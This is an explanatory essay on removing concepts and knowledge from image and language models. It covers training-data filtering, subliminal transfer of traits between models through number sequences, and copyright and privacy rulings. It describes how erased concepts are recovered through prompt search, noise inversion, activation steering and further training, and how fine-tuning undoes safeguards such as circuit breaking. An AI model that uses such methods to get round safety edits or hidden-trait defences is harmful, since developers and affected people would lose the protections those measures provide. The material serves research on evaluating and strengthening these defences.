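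Users also noticed that "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" no longer gave the results they expected, and some suspected that the company had removed artists' work from the data. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said it had not. He attributed the change to the new text encoder, because OpenAI's data contained many artists and celebrities and LAION's did not. If he was right, Rutkowski's name stopped producing his style even though his pictures were still in the training data, and someone who tested only his name could have wrongly concluded that the company had removed them.

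### A model trained without paintings

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) filtered out a much broader concept, art, in *Opt-In Art* (first titled *Art-Free Generative Models*). They wanted to know whether a model that had seen hardly any art could still learn an artist's style. They started with photographs captioned by a vision-language model, which made the captions more descriptive than alt text. A keyword filter removed 4.7 per cent of the image-caption pairs, and an image filter, which used CLIP to compare each picture with art-related terms, removed 16.7 per cent. That left 9.1 million pairs.

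The researchers inspected 10,000 pictures by hand before and after filtering. The number containing artwork fell from 315 to about 70, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, and the number containing paintings fell from 36 to zero. They estimate that a third of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain artwork.

They also used BERT, a language model trained only on text, instead of CLIP's text encoder. BERT may contain facts about Van Gogh, but it has never processed one of his paintings. They trained the rest of the model, including the decoder, from scratch.

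They then taught this model the styles of 17 artists, one at a time, using 9 to 50 paintings for each. For each artist, they trained a LoRA add-on to denoise the paintings when the prompt ended with a new style phrase. A second term in the training objective kept the model's response unchanged when the phrase was absent. In a user study, 76 per cent of participants thought the results matched the artist's style better than pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name.

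That comparison favours the new model, which had just trained on a hand-picked set of the artist's paintings. A better test is to use the same kind of add-on on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It worked about equally well there, so the earlier model's exposure to millions of artworks gave it little advantage. StyleAligned, which transfers a style from a reference picture, did benefit from that exposure. It scored 0.47 for style similarity on Stable Diffusion and 0.22 on the model initially trained without paintings.

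Ren and colleagues also estimated which training images contributed most to particular results. For a picture in the style of Matisse, the top five were all photographs. The model seems to have built the style largely from colours and shapes it learned elsewhere. Filtering should stop "starry night" from producing a Van Gogh by accident, since the model has no paintings to associate with the phrase, but it does little to stop someone who has twenty of his paintings and wants to imitate them. Ren and colleagues conclude that restricting training data may not be enough to protect artists' styles.

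### Filtering a subject out of text

In language models, filtering has made a subject much harder to restore. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that could be relevant to weapons and tested the result with a public set of questions designed as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

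Their filter has two stages. A language model first extracted key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, and a program flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. A classifier then judged whether each flagged document belonged to the subject. The terms are proxies, since they also occur in ordinary biology. In the data for the last phase of training, the program flagged 9.4 per cent of documents, and the classifier judged that nearly half of those did not belong to the subject. The whole filter took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

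The filtered models scored about as well as guessing when they had to rate each possible answer separately, and the researchers found no loss of general knowledge. Even after O'Brien and colleagues trained them for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, they still scored much lower on it than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a trained model's activations for an unwanted subject. It quickly lost its effect even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia text, which didn't change the filtered models' scores.

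O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that someone who can run a hundred steps could easily run more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain.

The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. The researchers had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A model that had never trained on the Harry Potter books could also answer questions about a chapter pasted into the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about models with online search, which can retrieve what the filter removed. Circuit breaking reduced the use of supplied passages, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining the two methods.

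O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

### Deleting words instead of documents

A model can learn from a short passage even if the rest of the document is about another subject. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from English documents that quoted a few French sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

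One measure of the effect is how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model does. When medical tokens were deleted from the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were deleted instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with the size of the model. Performance fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects, so the unintended damage was mostly to a subject closely related to medicine. Editing an image model to erase a concept also mostly damages related concepts.

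Rathi and Radford want to remove tokens that make the model better at medicine, but they acknowledge that their classifier identifies tokens about medicine instead. Although the two groups overlap, some text improves a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge. A filter for horses has the same problem with pictures of donkeys and saddles, which contain no horse but teach the model about legs, manes and riding.

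### Working out the missing fact

Even a filter that removes every statement of a fact may leave enough hints to infer it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can make such an inference during training, without anyone putting the hints together in a prompt.

Researchers gave five large cities meaningless names, so Paris became "City 50337", and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city about its distance and direction from known places. A typical statement gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. No single statement identifies the city. One exact distance puts it somewhere on a circle around Sydney, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third picks one of them. The researchers excluded known places within 2,000 kilometres to rule out easy guesses.

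After training, the researchers asked the model which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there. It answered correctly more often than a baseline that accounted for lucky guesses, although the prompt contained no distances and the model wrote out no reasoning. In another task, a model trained on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks used to compare them. But the ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some simple mathematical functions from examples.

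This is limited evidence against filtering. The models had already learned a great deal about Paris, and the new training only connected a label to that knowledge. A filter that removed Paris would remove most of that knowledge. The hints were also far more concentrated than they would be in a web-scale collection. The coin task is closer to recovering a censored fact, because the model had no earlier knowledge of the coin, but a single probability is much simpler than a scientific procedure or the plot of a novel. Treutlein and colleagues leave open how far the ability extends to more complex facts.

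In 2026, Rathi and Radford tested two versions of their filter. One let the model read medical tokens as context without training it to predict them, and the other replaced the tokens with a placeholder. They suspected that the first version would let the model learn something about medicine from context, and cite Treutlein and colleagues as one reason. Restoring the model's medical ability took about four times as much further training after the placeholder version as after the first. The difference fits their suspicion, but it doesn't show that the model inferred any particular fact.

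### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter that checks what a text is about also fails if the relevant information isn't in the text's meaning. Cloud and colleagues described such a case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the set-up. A "teacher" model gets an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and continues sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". A "student" model then trains on these numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat.

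In the original experiments, this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why that should help. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\Delta$ to them. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how strongly each parameter affects the output. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^{T}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. To see whether this change goes in the teacher's direction, multiply the two:

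$$\Delta \cdot \big(\eta J^{T}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher's parameters, including those behind its preference for cats. The argument covers a single step from a shared starting point. If the two models started with different parameters, the same parameter could have a different role in each, and the calculation would no longer apply.

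Later work has weakened the condition of a shared base model but not removed it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeated the number experiment with small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. The table shows how often a student preferred the animal more strongly than did any comparison student trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Runs with a stronger preference than any comparison student (%) | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
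|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different order of data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters and order of data | 19 | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14 | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models therefore occurred but was usually weak. It may be stronger with more varied data, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites transfer between models that occurred when the teacher's prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

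Tang and colleagues also tested what in the numbers caused the effect. They counted how often the biased teacher used each number, then drew new numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia, these random sequences still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect. A number that the teacher uses unusually often therefore works rather like a proxy for the animal, though no human reader would connect them. In OLMo, the random sequences retained only 5 to 36 per cent of the effect, and in earlier tests on larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of it.

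Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) finds that the student mainly learns a single vector that shifts its activations towards the trait, and that this happens only when training changes a small add-on such as a LoRA. Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all of a model's parameters, so transfer doesn't seem to depend on the add-on.

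Checking the meaning of training data is a poor defence. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which student models acquired a teacher's trait even when the training text was paraphrased or contradicted the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also acquire related traits, sometimes more strongly than the original trait, so a developer who tests only for the expected trait could miss them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a defence that needs no description of the trait. It compares the changes that different datasets cause in a model, because the change due to the trait is nearly the same each time while the changes due to the tasks vary in size.

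Most of these experiments concern preferences for things the student already knew about, such as cats. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that a model could learn the plot of a book from number sequences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies covered only language models and could not establish whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or just the concept. Developers who filter data should check where the data came from as well as what they contain, because many training sets now include text or captions written by other models.

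### What absence guarantees

Information theory gives a precise version of the guarantee. Let $T$ be the details of the target, such as how a character looks or what happens in a book. Let $D$ be everything that went into the model's training, and $M$ the finished model. If $M$ depends on $T$ only through $D$, then

$$I(M;T) \le I(D;T)$$

where $I$ is again the information two variables share. Training cannot add information about the target that the data lacked. If $D$ contained none, no prompt could retrieve any from the model, whether it used the name, an alias or a proxy. No edit to a trained model comes with such a guarantee, which is partly why researchers use retrained models as a standard for judging erasure.

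The guarantee requires a strict reading of "everything". $D$ includes the data used to train the text encoder and any model that wrote captions or training text, as well as hints in documents that never mention the target. Few filters could bring $I(D;T)$ to zero without removing much else, because other pictures and texts usually refer to, imitate or describe a concept that people want removed.

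The inequality also does not cover what happens after training. A prompt can supply a missing fact, a search tool can retrieve it, and further training can teach it. Creţu and colleagues found that further training could restore a concept even when a perfect filter had removed it from the original data, and that twenty paintings were enough to restore an artist's style.

Filtering also requires the developer to know which concept to exclude before training begins. This is feasible for a subject such as dangerous biology, which developers can define years ahead. But an artist who objects to imitations the week after a model's release would have to wait for the next model to have their work filtered out.

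## What complete removal could mean, and how it is tested

A developer who says that a model no longer contains Van Gogh's style could mean at least five things. The weakest is that the model doesn't produce the style when a prompt names him. The most demanding is that the model is what it would have been without his paintings in its training data. Researchers have tested edited models against several of these meanings, and an edit that looks almost perfect on one test can fail badly on another.

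Let $X_T$ be the set of pictures that show the target, and let $q(c)$ be the probability that the edited model produces a picture in $X_T$ for the prompt $c$.

### No target when the prompt names it

The weakest definition requires $q(c) \le \varepsilon$ for every prompt that contains the target's name, where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. To test it, a researcher generates pictures from such prompts and uses a classifier to count how many show the target. The model may still produce the target occasionally even if the test finds none. UCE's test on French horns produced none in 500 pictures, but if the true rate were 0.6 per cent, a sample that size would contain none about one time in twenty.

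Many methods come close to this standard. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. A classifier recognised the object in 75 per cent of pictures from the unedited model, 0.5 per cent after ESD and 11 per cent after UCE. UCE did much worse on golf balls, which still appeared 69 per cent of the time.

The definition does not cover aliases, instances or proxies. Liu and Zhang object that existing methods constrain the model only on a limited set of prompts. In their view, a concept is not gone if a small change to the prompt or the parameters can bring it back.

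### No target on any prompt

A stronger definition requires $q(c) \le \varepsilon$ for every possible prompt, including "a jockey at the racetrack" and "videogame, plumber". Wang and colleagues' lower bound on damage assumes this standard. An automated search can show that a model fails the standard by finding a prompt with $q(c) > \varepsilon$, but no finite test can show that a model meets it.

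The definition is too easy to satisfy in one respect. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that produced only random noise would pass. A tester must therefore also check what the model can still do. The definition is also too strict, because a long enough description specifies a picture of Mario almost completely, and a model that follows descriptions well will draw him whatever the developer has erased.

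A more practical version averages over the prompts that people really type:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim U}\,[\,q(c)\,] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $U$ is the distribution of users' prompts, which a developer can sample. However, an average over $U$ can hide prompts that always produce the erased concept. If one prompt in 10,000 is "starry night" and it produces Van Gogh's style every time, it adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average.

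Someone also has to decide what belongs in $X_T$. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's, and whether erasing Munch's should then leave Van Gogh's intact. Until this is decided, a tester who gets a picture resembling Munch's work after Van Gogh's style is erased can't tell whether the erasure was incomplete or a related style was kept as intended.

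### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an edit might stop a model from producing a concept. Bayes' rule makes the difference clear:

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ is how readily the model produces the picture $x$ without a prompt, and $p(c \mid x)$ is how strongly it associates that picture with the prompt $c$. *Guidance-based avoidance* changes the association with the target's name, so that prompting with the name no longer produces the target. *Destruction-based removal* makes $p(x)$ small for pictures of the target. An edit that only weakens the association between "horse" and pictures of horses can leave "jockey" associated with them, whereas an edit that makes those pictures unlikely in general should also make "jockey" produce fewer of them.

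The experiments tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three artists' styles. One method, gradient ascent, makes the model less likely to produce pictures of the target concept. Another, Task Vector, trains a copy of the model to be better at producing the target, then moves the original model's parameters in the opposite direction. Every column of the table except the last gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the target. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts.

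| Method | Prompt names the target | Search for text embeddings | Finishing a half-made picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
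| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All the methods do well in the first column, but four do badly in the second. For the half-made pictures, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. STEREO resisted the embedding search well but produced the target in 21 per cent of these pictures, or 3 per cent when the original model ran only the first five steps.

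Task Vector resisted both of those tests, but when the researchers masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* and had the edited model fill in the gap, the result was recognisably the painting. Across all the pictures in this test, a classifier detected the target in at least 62 per cent after every method. These scores are less useful because the classifier was run on the whole picture, including the unmasked part that already showed the target.

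In the test with extra noise, the researchers added random noise after each denoising step, repeated the process several times and kept the picture most similar to the target. Because they kept the closest match, these figures show whether the target can reappear but overstate how often it would. In one case, the extra noise brought back a church that two kinds of automated search through text inputs had failed to recover.

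ESD and UCE mostly fit the avoidance category and gradient ascent mostly fits the destruction category, but Lu and colleagues found that several methods fit neither neatly. The methods that withstood most of the tests also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

The test with half-made pictures may be the closest of these to an ordinary proxy. When a prompt mentions a jockey, a rider can start to take shape in the early steps, and the edited model must then complete a picture in which a horse is the most likely thing underneath. Here, the original model isn't needed to start the picture.

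### No recoverable trace inside the model

The next definition concerns what someone could get out of the model with access to its internal workings. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be a set of permitted interventions on the generation process, such as choosing the starting noise or adding something to the activations, with the parameters left alone. The definition requires

$$q_i(c) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every intervention } i \in \mathcal{I} \text{ and every prompt } c$$

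where $q_i$ is the probability of the target under the intervention $i$. Everything depends on $\mathcal{I}$. If the tester may replace all the activations with the original model's, the target will come back after almost any edit. LEACE's linear guardedness avoids this problem by covering only what a linear predictor can read from one set of activations, which is much less than a whole image model computes.

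With a suitable sampling procedure, a diffusion model turns a given starting noise into one particular picture. Researchers can approximately reverse this to estimate which noise would produce an existing picture. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) did this for models edited with nine methods to erase six concepts, including churches, nudity and Van Gogh's style. The edited models could regenerate pictures of the erased concepts from the estimated noise with good accuracy.

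The starting noises were also about as likely as those for ordinary photographs. The researchers measured this with a ratio that is 1 if pictures of the erased concept are no less likely than other pictures. Their illustration of a thorough erasure has a ratio of 43, but the highest they measured was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD. They also found at least ten clearly different starting noises for each picture they examined for this. They conclude that earlier methods did not truly erase the concepts.

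The evidence is weaker than this conclusion, because of how likelihood works for random noise. For a vector $z$ of independent, normally distributed numbers,

$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

so the likelihood depends only on the vector's length. Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 16,384 numbers, and nearly every random draw has a length close to $\sqrt{16384} = 128$. The figures for one church picture imply a length of about 126, so its starting noise counts as likely. But one lottery ticket is as likely to come up as another, and that doesn't make any particular ticket likely to win. A user's chance of getting a church depends on the total probability of all the noises that lead to one, which this test doesn't measure.

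Rusanovsky and colleagues also cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and found a starting noise for the scrambled picture. The edited model regenerated it, though much less accurately and from a less likely noise, about 133 in length. A developer would not expect a model to have learned a scrambled church, so the test must partly detect a general ability to reproduce whatever picture the researcher supplies. Rusanovsky and colleagues accept this, because they define memory as the ability to generate a picture, whether that ability comes from training on it or from generalising.

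### Adding the original model's signal

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues tested whether a small change to a model's activations could restore an erased concept. Their method, SAE-Audit, uses sparse autoencoders trained on the original model. They compared pairs of prompts for the same scene, such as one with a cat and one with a dog, and looked for features that distinguish the two in the original model but hardly do so in the edited one. For example, a feature that is 3 units higher for cats than for dogs in the original model but 0.3 units higher after the edit is a strong candidate.

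SAE-Audit then adds the original model's differences for 30 such features to the edited model's activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is an activation vector, $\alpha$ is the strength, and $v$ is the direction built from the selected features, which stays the same for all test prompts. Shi and colleagues also added the same amounts to randomly chosen features. They counted a concept as recovered if the selected features produced it at least 20 percentage points more often than the random ones and the difference was statistically significant.

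They applied this to six erasure methods and 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough successfully erased pictures to test. The concept returned in 40 of them:

| Type of concept | Combinations recovered | Combinations tested |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 26 | 28 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 9 | 20 |
| Artists' styles | 5 | 19 |

In all five cases where a style was recovered, it was Georges Seurat's. Monet's style never returned, and Pikachu appeared in at most a quarter of the pictures, depending on the erasure method. A simpler intervention, which adds the average difference between all the activations, was better at restoring the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Ernst Ludwig Kirchner, so the low figures don't establish that the edits removed styles more thoroughly than objects. A style may be spread over too many features for 30 of them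 to restore it.

The main results are exploratory because the researchers tried two ways of choosing where to intervene, reused the same test scenes for both and counted the better result. They then fixed the procedure and ran a new test on cats after UCE. A detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, which is below their own threshold for recovery, and in none of 48 with random features. In a separate sample judged by people, 10 of 20 pictures showed both the cat and the prompted scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. The detector can also respond to fragments, such as cat fur without a cat. In a small test on FLUX, the target appeared in 11 of 48 pictures with the selected features and 8 of 48 with random ones.

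The more basic caveat is that the added signal comes from the original model. Shi and colleagues found that this signal can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The edited model may have kept its information about cats and lost only the link between the word "cat" and that information, or it may be drawing a cat largely from the information the researchers added. Adding the same signal to a model trained without any cats would help distinguish these explanations.

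Even the second explanation matters for proxies. If an edited model still draws a horse whenever a certain signal appears in its activations, any word that triggers the signal, such as "jockey", will make the model draw a horse.

None of these experiments found an edit that removes every recoverable trace of the concept and keeps the model useful. Gradient ascent came closest in Lu and colleagues' tests, but the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only about half of the edited model's pictures.

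### No quick return after further training

People often train published models further, so a developer may want the target to stay erased after further training. On this definition, $q(c)$ must remain below $\varepsilon$ after $k$ more training steps on any data from a specified collection. If the collection includes pictures of the target, no useful model can meet the definition for large $k$, because people can teach a useful model new concepts. Liu and Zhang call this the personalisation–erasure paradox, since the techniques that let users add their own dog or face to a model can also add back an erased concept.

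A fairer requirement is that restoring the target should take at least as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Few experiments include that comparison. Liu and Zhang compare the restored models with the unedited one:

| Average recognition of ten erased objects (%) | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| After erasure | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| After training on pictures of the object (DreamBooth) | 47.0 | 58.3 |
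| After training that reverses ESD's objective | 76.7 | 48.8 |

The unedited model's figure was 74.9 per cent, so reversing ESD's objective completely undid the erasure on average. The reversal did the same for artists' styles, where a similarity score fell from 0.219 to 0.093 after erasure and rose to 0.217 after the reversal.

It is less clear that these results show the edited models had kept the erased concept. DreamBooth teaches a model something new from a few pictures, and Ren and colleagues had similar success teaching artists' styles to a model that had never trained on paintings. DreamBooth also reduced the recognition of golf balls after UCE from 69 to 15 per cent, so the results partly depend on how well the new training worked. For the reversed objective, the notation doesn't specify whether the training target comes from the edited model or the original. If it comes from the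 original, the procedure teaches the concept again and isn't evidence that the edited model had kept it.

Liu and Zhang timed the restoration of only one object, a cassette player, which took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Even the unedited model produced a recognisable cassette player only 7 per cent of the time, so this timing is a poor guide to how long other objects would take. Still, anyone who has pictures of the target can probably restore it with little computation.

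### Concepts that return by accident

An erased concept can also come back when nobody is trying to restore it. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased concepts with seven methods and then trained the edited models on other concepts of the same kind. For example, they erased 100 celebrities and then trained on randomly selected pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often the erased concepts appeared before and after this training for four of the methods.

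| Method | Erased celebrities, before and after (%) | Erased objects, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 |

This is better evidence that an edit can leave a concept in place. The new pictures excluded the erased celebrities, so the model could not have learned those faces from the new pictures. After MACE erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps on 250 pictures were enough to start bringing the celebrities back. The researchers call the new training data unrelated, but it showed other celebrities, who are similar to the erased ones. Training on landscapes might have had less effect.

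UCE was much more stable, perhaps because it changes the response to the name directly and leaves most of the network unchanged. When the researchers trained only a LoRA after UCE, they found no sign of the erased concepts returning. But UCE failed most of Lu and colleagues' other tests, and DreamBooth could restore concepts UCE had erased. A concept that doesn't return accidentally may therefore still be in the model, and the definitions of removal can't be ranked so that a method that passes one test also passes all the easier ones.

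Further training sometimes brought the erased concept back through a different word. After cars had been erased, for example, a prompt for an aeroplane could produce a car. ESD, UCE, MACE and a fourth method, SDD, all had this problem in at least one experiment. A developer who checks for leakage only before release would miss it.

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on a linear model, $\epsilon_W(x_t) = W x_t$, which estimates the noise in a noisy picture $x_t$. Let $P_C$ project onto the directions that represent the erased concept. They define successful erasure as $P_C W = 0$ and argue that further training undoes it whenever the new training directions overlap with the erased ones. But under their assumptions, the gradient in the erased directions is

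$$P_C \nabla_W \mathcal{L}_t = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_C$$

where $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise at step $t$. The new pictures don't appear in this expression, so their overlap with the erased concept makes no difference to it. The gradient arises because the added noise has components in every direction, and training teaches the model to remove noise in the erased directions too. Learning to remove noise there isn't the same as learning to draw the concept. The experiments are good evidence that concepts return, but this calculation doesn't explain why.

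### Equivalence to a model that never had the target

The most demanding definition refers to how a model came about. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. For every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{edited model} \in S] = \Pr[\text{retrained model} \in S]$$

where the retrained model comes from the same training process without the target's data. If this holds, no test of any kind can tell the two apart better than by guessing. Approximate versions allow a small difference between the probabilities, and a weaker version compares only the pictures that the models produce.

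The direct test is to retrain a model without data on the target concept and compare it with the edited one. This is possible in small experiments, but retraining a large model brings back the expense that editing is meant to avoid. The developer must also decide which data count as data on the target, as with any filter.

None of the edits compared here comes with a proof of such equivalence. ESD has a different aim, which is to train the network to steer away from Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him. A network that had never trained on his paintings would not be expected to do this, and the edited network must still contain information about the style to do it.

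A retrained model can also fail the other definitions. Rusanovsky and colleagues note that a model may produce unwanted pictures that were not in its training data, and Creţu and colleagues' filtered models could still draw a child wearing glasses. Equivalence guarantees that the target's data had no influence, but the model may still be able to produce the target.

### Rebuilding a concept from parts

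A model that can draw horses and stripes may be able to draw a passable zebra without having trained on one. Similarly, an edited model that produces the target may have assembled it from parts that the developer meant to keep. This is an objection to tests based on outputs, and to many based on further training or on activations. To prevent such assembly, the developer would have to remove the parts as well, or stop the model from combining them.

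One reply is that only outputs matter. If a company doesn't want its character in other people's advertisements, it makes no difference to the company whether a model stored the character or rebuilt it. The same goes for sexual pictures of real people. On this view, researchers should stop asking what is inside the model and measure how often it produces the unwanted output.

The reply is convincing when the aim is to block certain pictures and the developer controls how people use the model. In that case, an output filter may work as well as an edit, and equivalence to a retrained model is the wrong standard because a retrained model may still rebuild the target. The reply is less convincing for a model that people can download, because they can also change it. The model's outputs after those changes matter too, and what remains inside the model affects how easily people can bring the target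 back.

The objection is also weaker for proxies than for detailed descriptions. A model could draw Mario from a long description by following the instructions, but "videogame, plumber" doesn't supply his features, so a model that draws him from those words must have learned that combination of features in training.

A tester could separate the two by running the same prompts through a comparable model trained without the target:

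$$q_{\text{edited}}(c) - q_{\text{never trained}}(c)$$

Suppose a long description produces Mario 30 per cent of the time in both models. The difference is zero, so the prompt and the model's general abilities can account for every appearance of Mario in the edited model. If "videogame, plumber" produces him 30 per cent of the time in the edited model and never in the other, the whole 30 per cent is leakage.

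### Whether a model contains a copy

Whether a model stores a work matters in copyright law. If the model's parameters are themselves a copy of a protected work, the developer may infringe copyright by distributing the model, even if no user ever generates the work. Two courts considered this in November 2025 and reached different results.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty withdrew its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It still claimed that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this claim on 4 November. According to a summary by the legal publisher Chambers, the court held that an infringing article can be intangible, but that the model's weights did not reproduce Getty's images.

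On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court ruled on a case that GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, had brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court found that memorising the lyrics in the language model and delivering them to a user were both acts of reproduction. German law's exception for text and data mining covers the copying needed to compile training data, but the court held that it doesn't cover training the model itself.

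The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its pictures, so the London court didn't have to decide what would follow if it did. GEMA's case depended on memorisation, and users could retrieve the lyrics with simple prompts.

Both cases went to appeal. The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and the company took its argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain a copy. If the court agrees, erasing Getty's pictures from the parameters might not help Stability AI, since the claim would no longer depend on what the parameters contain.

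OpenAI's appeal was pending in April 2026. At that time, the law professor Förster (2026) noted that some legal scholars agreed with the finding that the model contained reproductions. The official text of the ruling (Gesetze Bayern, 2025) lists the appeal at Munich's higher regional court without a decision date.

In July 2026, the same Munich court held Suno, a company whose models generate songs, liable for damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). The court again found that memorisation in the model was reproduction. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that it compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store works in an altered and incomplete form.

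Under the Munich court's reasoning, blocking a song's title may not be enough, because if other prompts still retrieve the lyrics, the model plausibly still contains a copy. A developer would have to show at least that nobody can extract the text by reasonable means, which is closer to the definition that covers every prompt. The reasoning is harder to apply to a horse or a general style, because neither is a particular work.

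The ruling is also relevant to indirect prompts. The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because it controls the model and the prompts were simple, but accepted that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes an infringing output. Running an automated search for inputs that restore Mario presumably counts as provocation, while typing "videogame, plumber" hardly does. If courts adopt that distinction, developers have more reason to worry about ordinary proxies than about the elaborate attacks that many papers test.

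Developers may be liable for their models' outputs even if the models contain no copies of copyrighted works. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when responses from its Gemini models infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

### Personal data

Article 17 of the GDPR grants a right to deletion but sets no test for trained models. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gave more detailed guidance in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant.

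This standard covers more than prompts that contain a person's name. If a model no longer reveals a private address when given the name, but does when given a description of the person's job and town, a query can still obtain the address. The standard also covers extraction from the parameters. But it considers only the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, so an input or starting noise that could in theory reproduce the data would not necessarily matter. The standard is a test of whether a model is anonymous, and does not cover everything a developer must do after a request for deletion.

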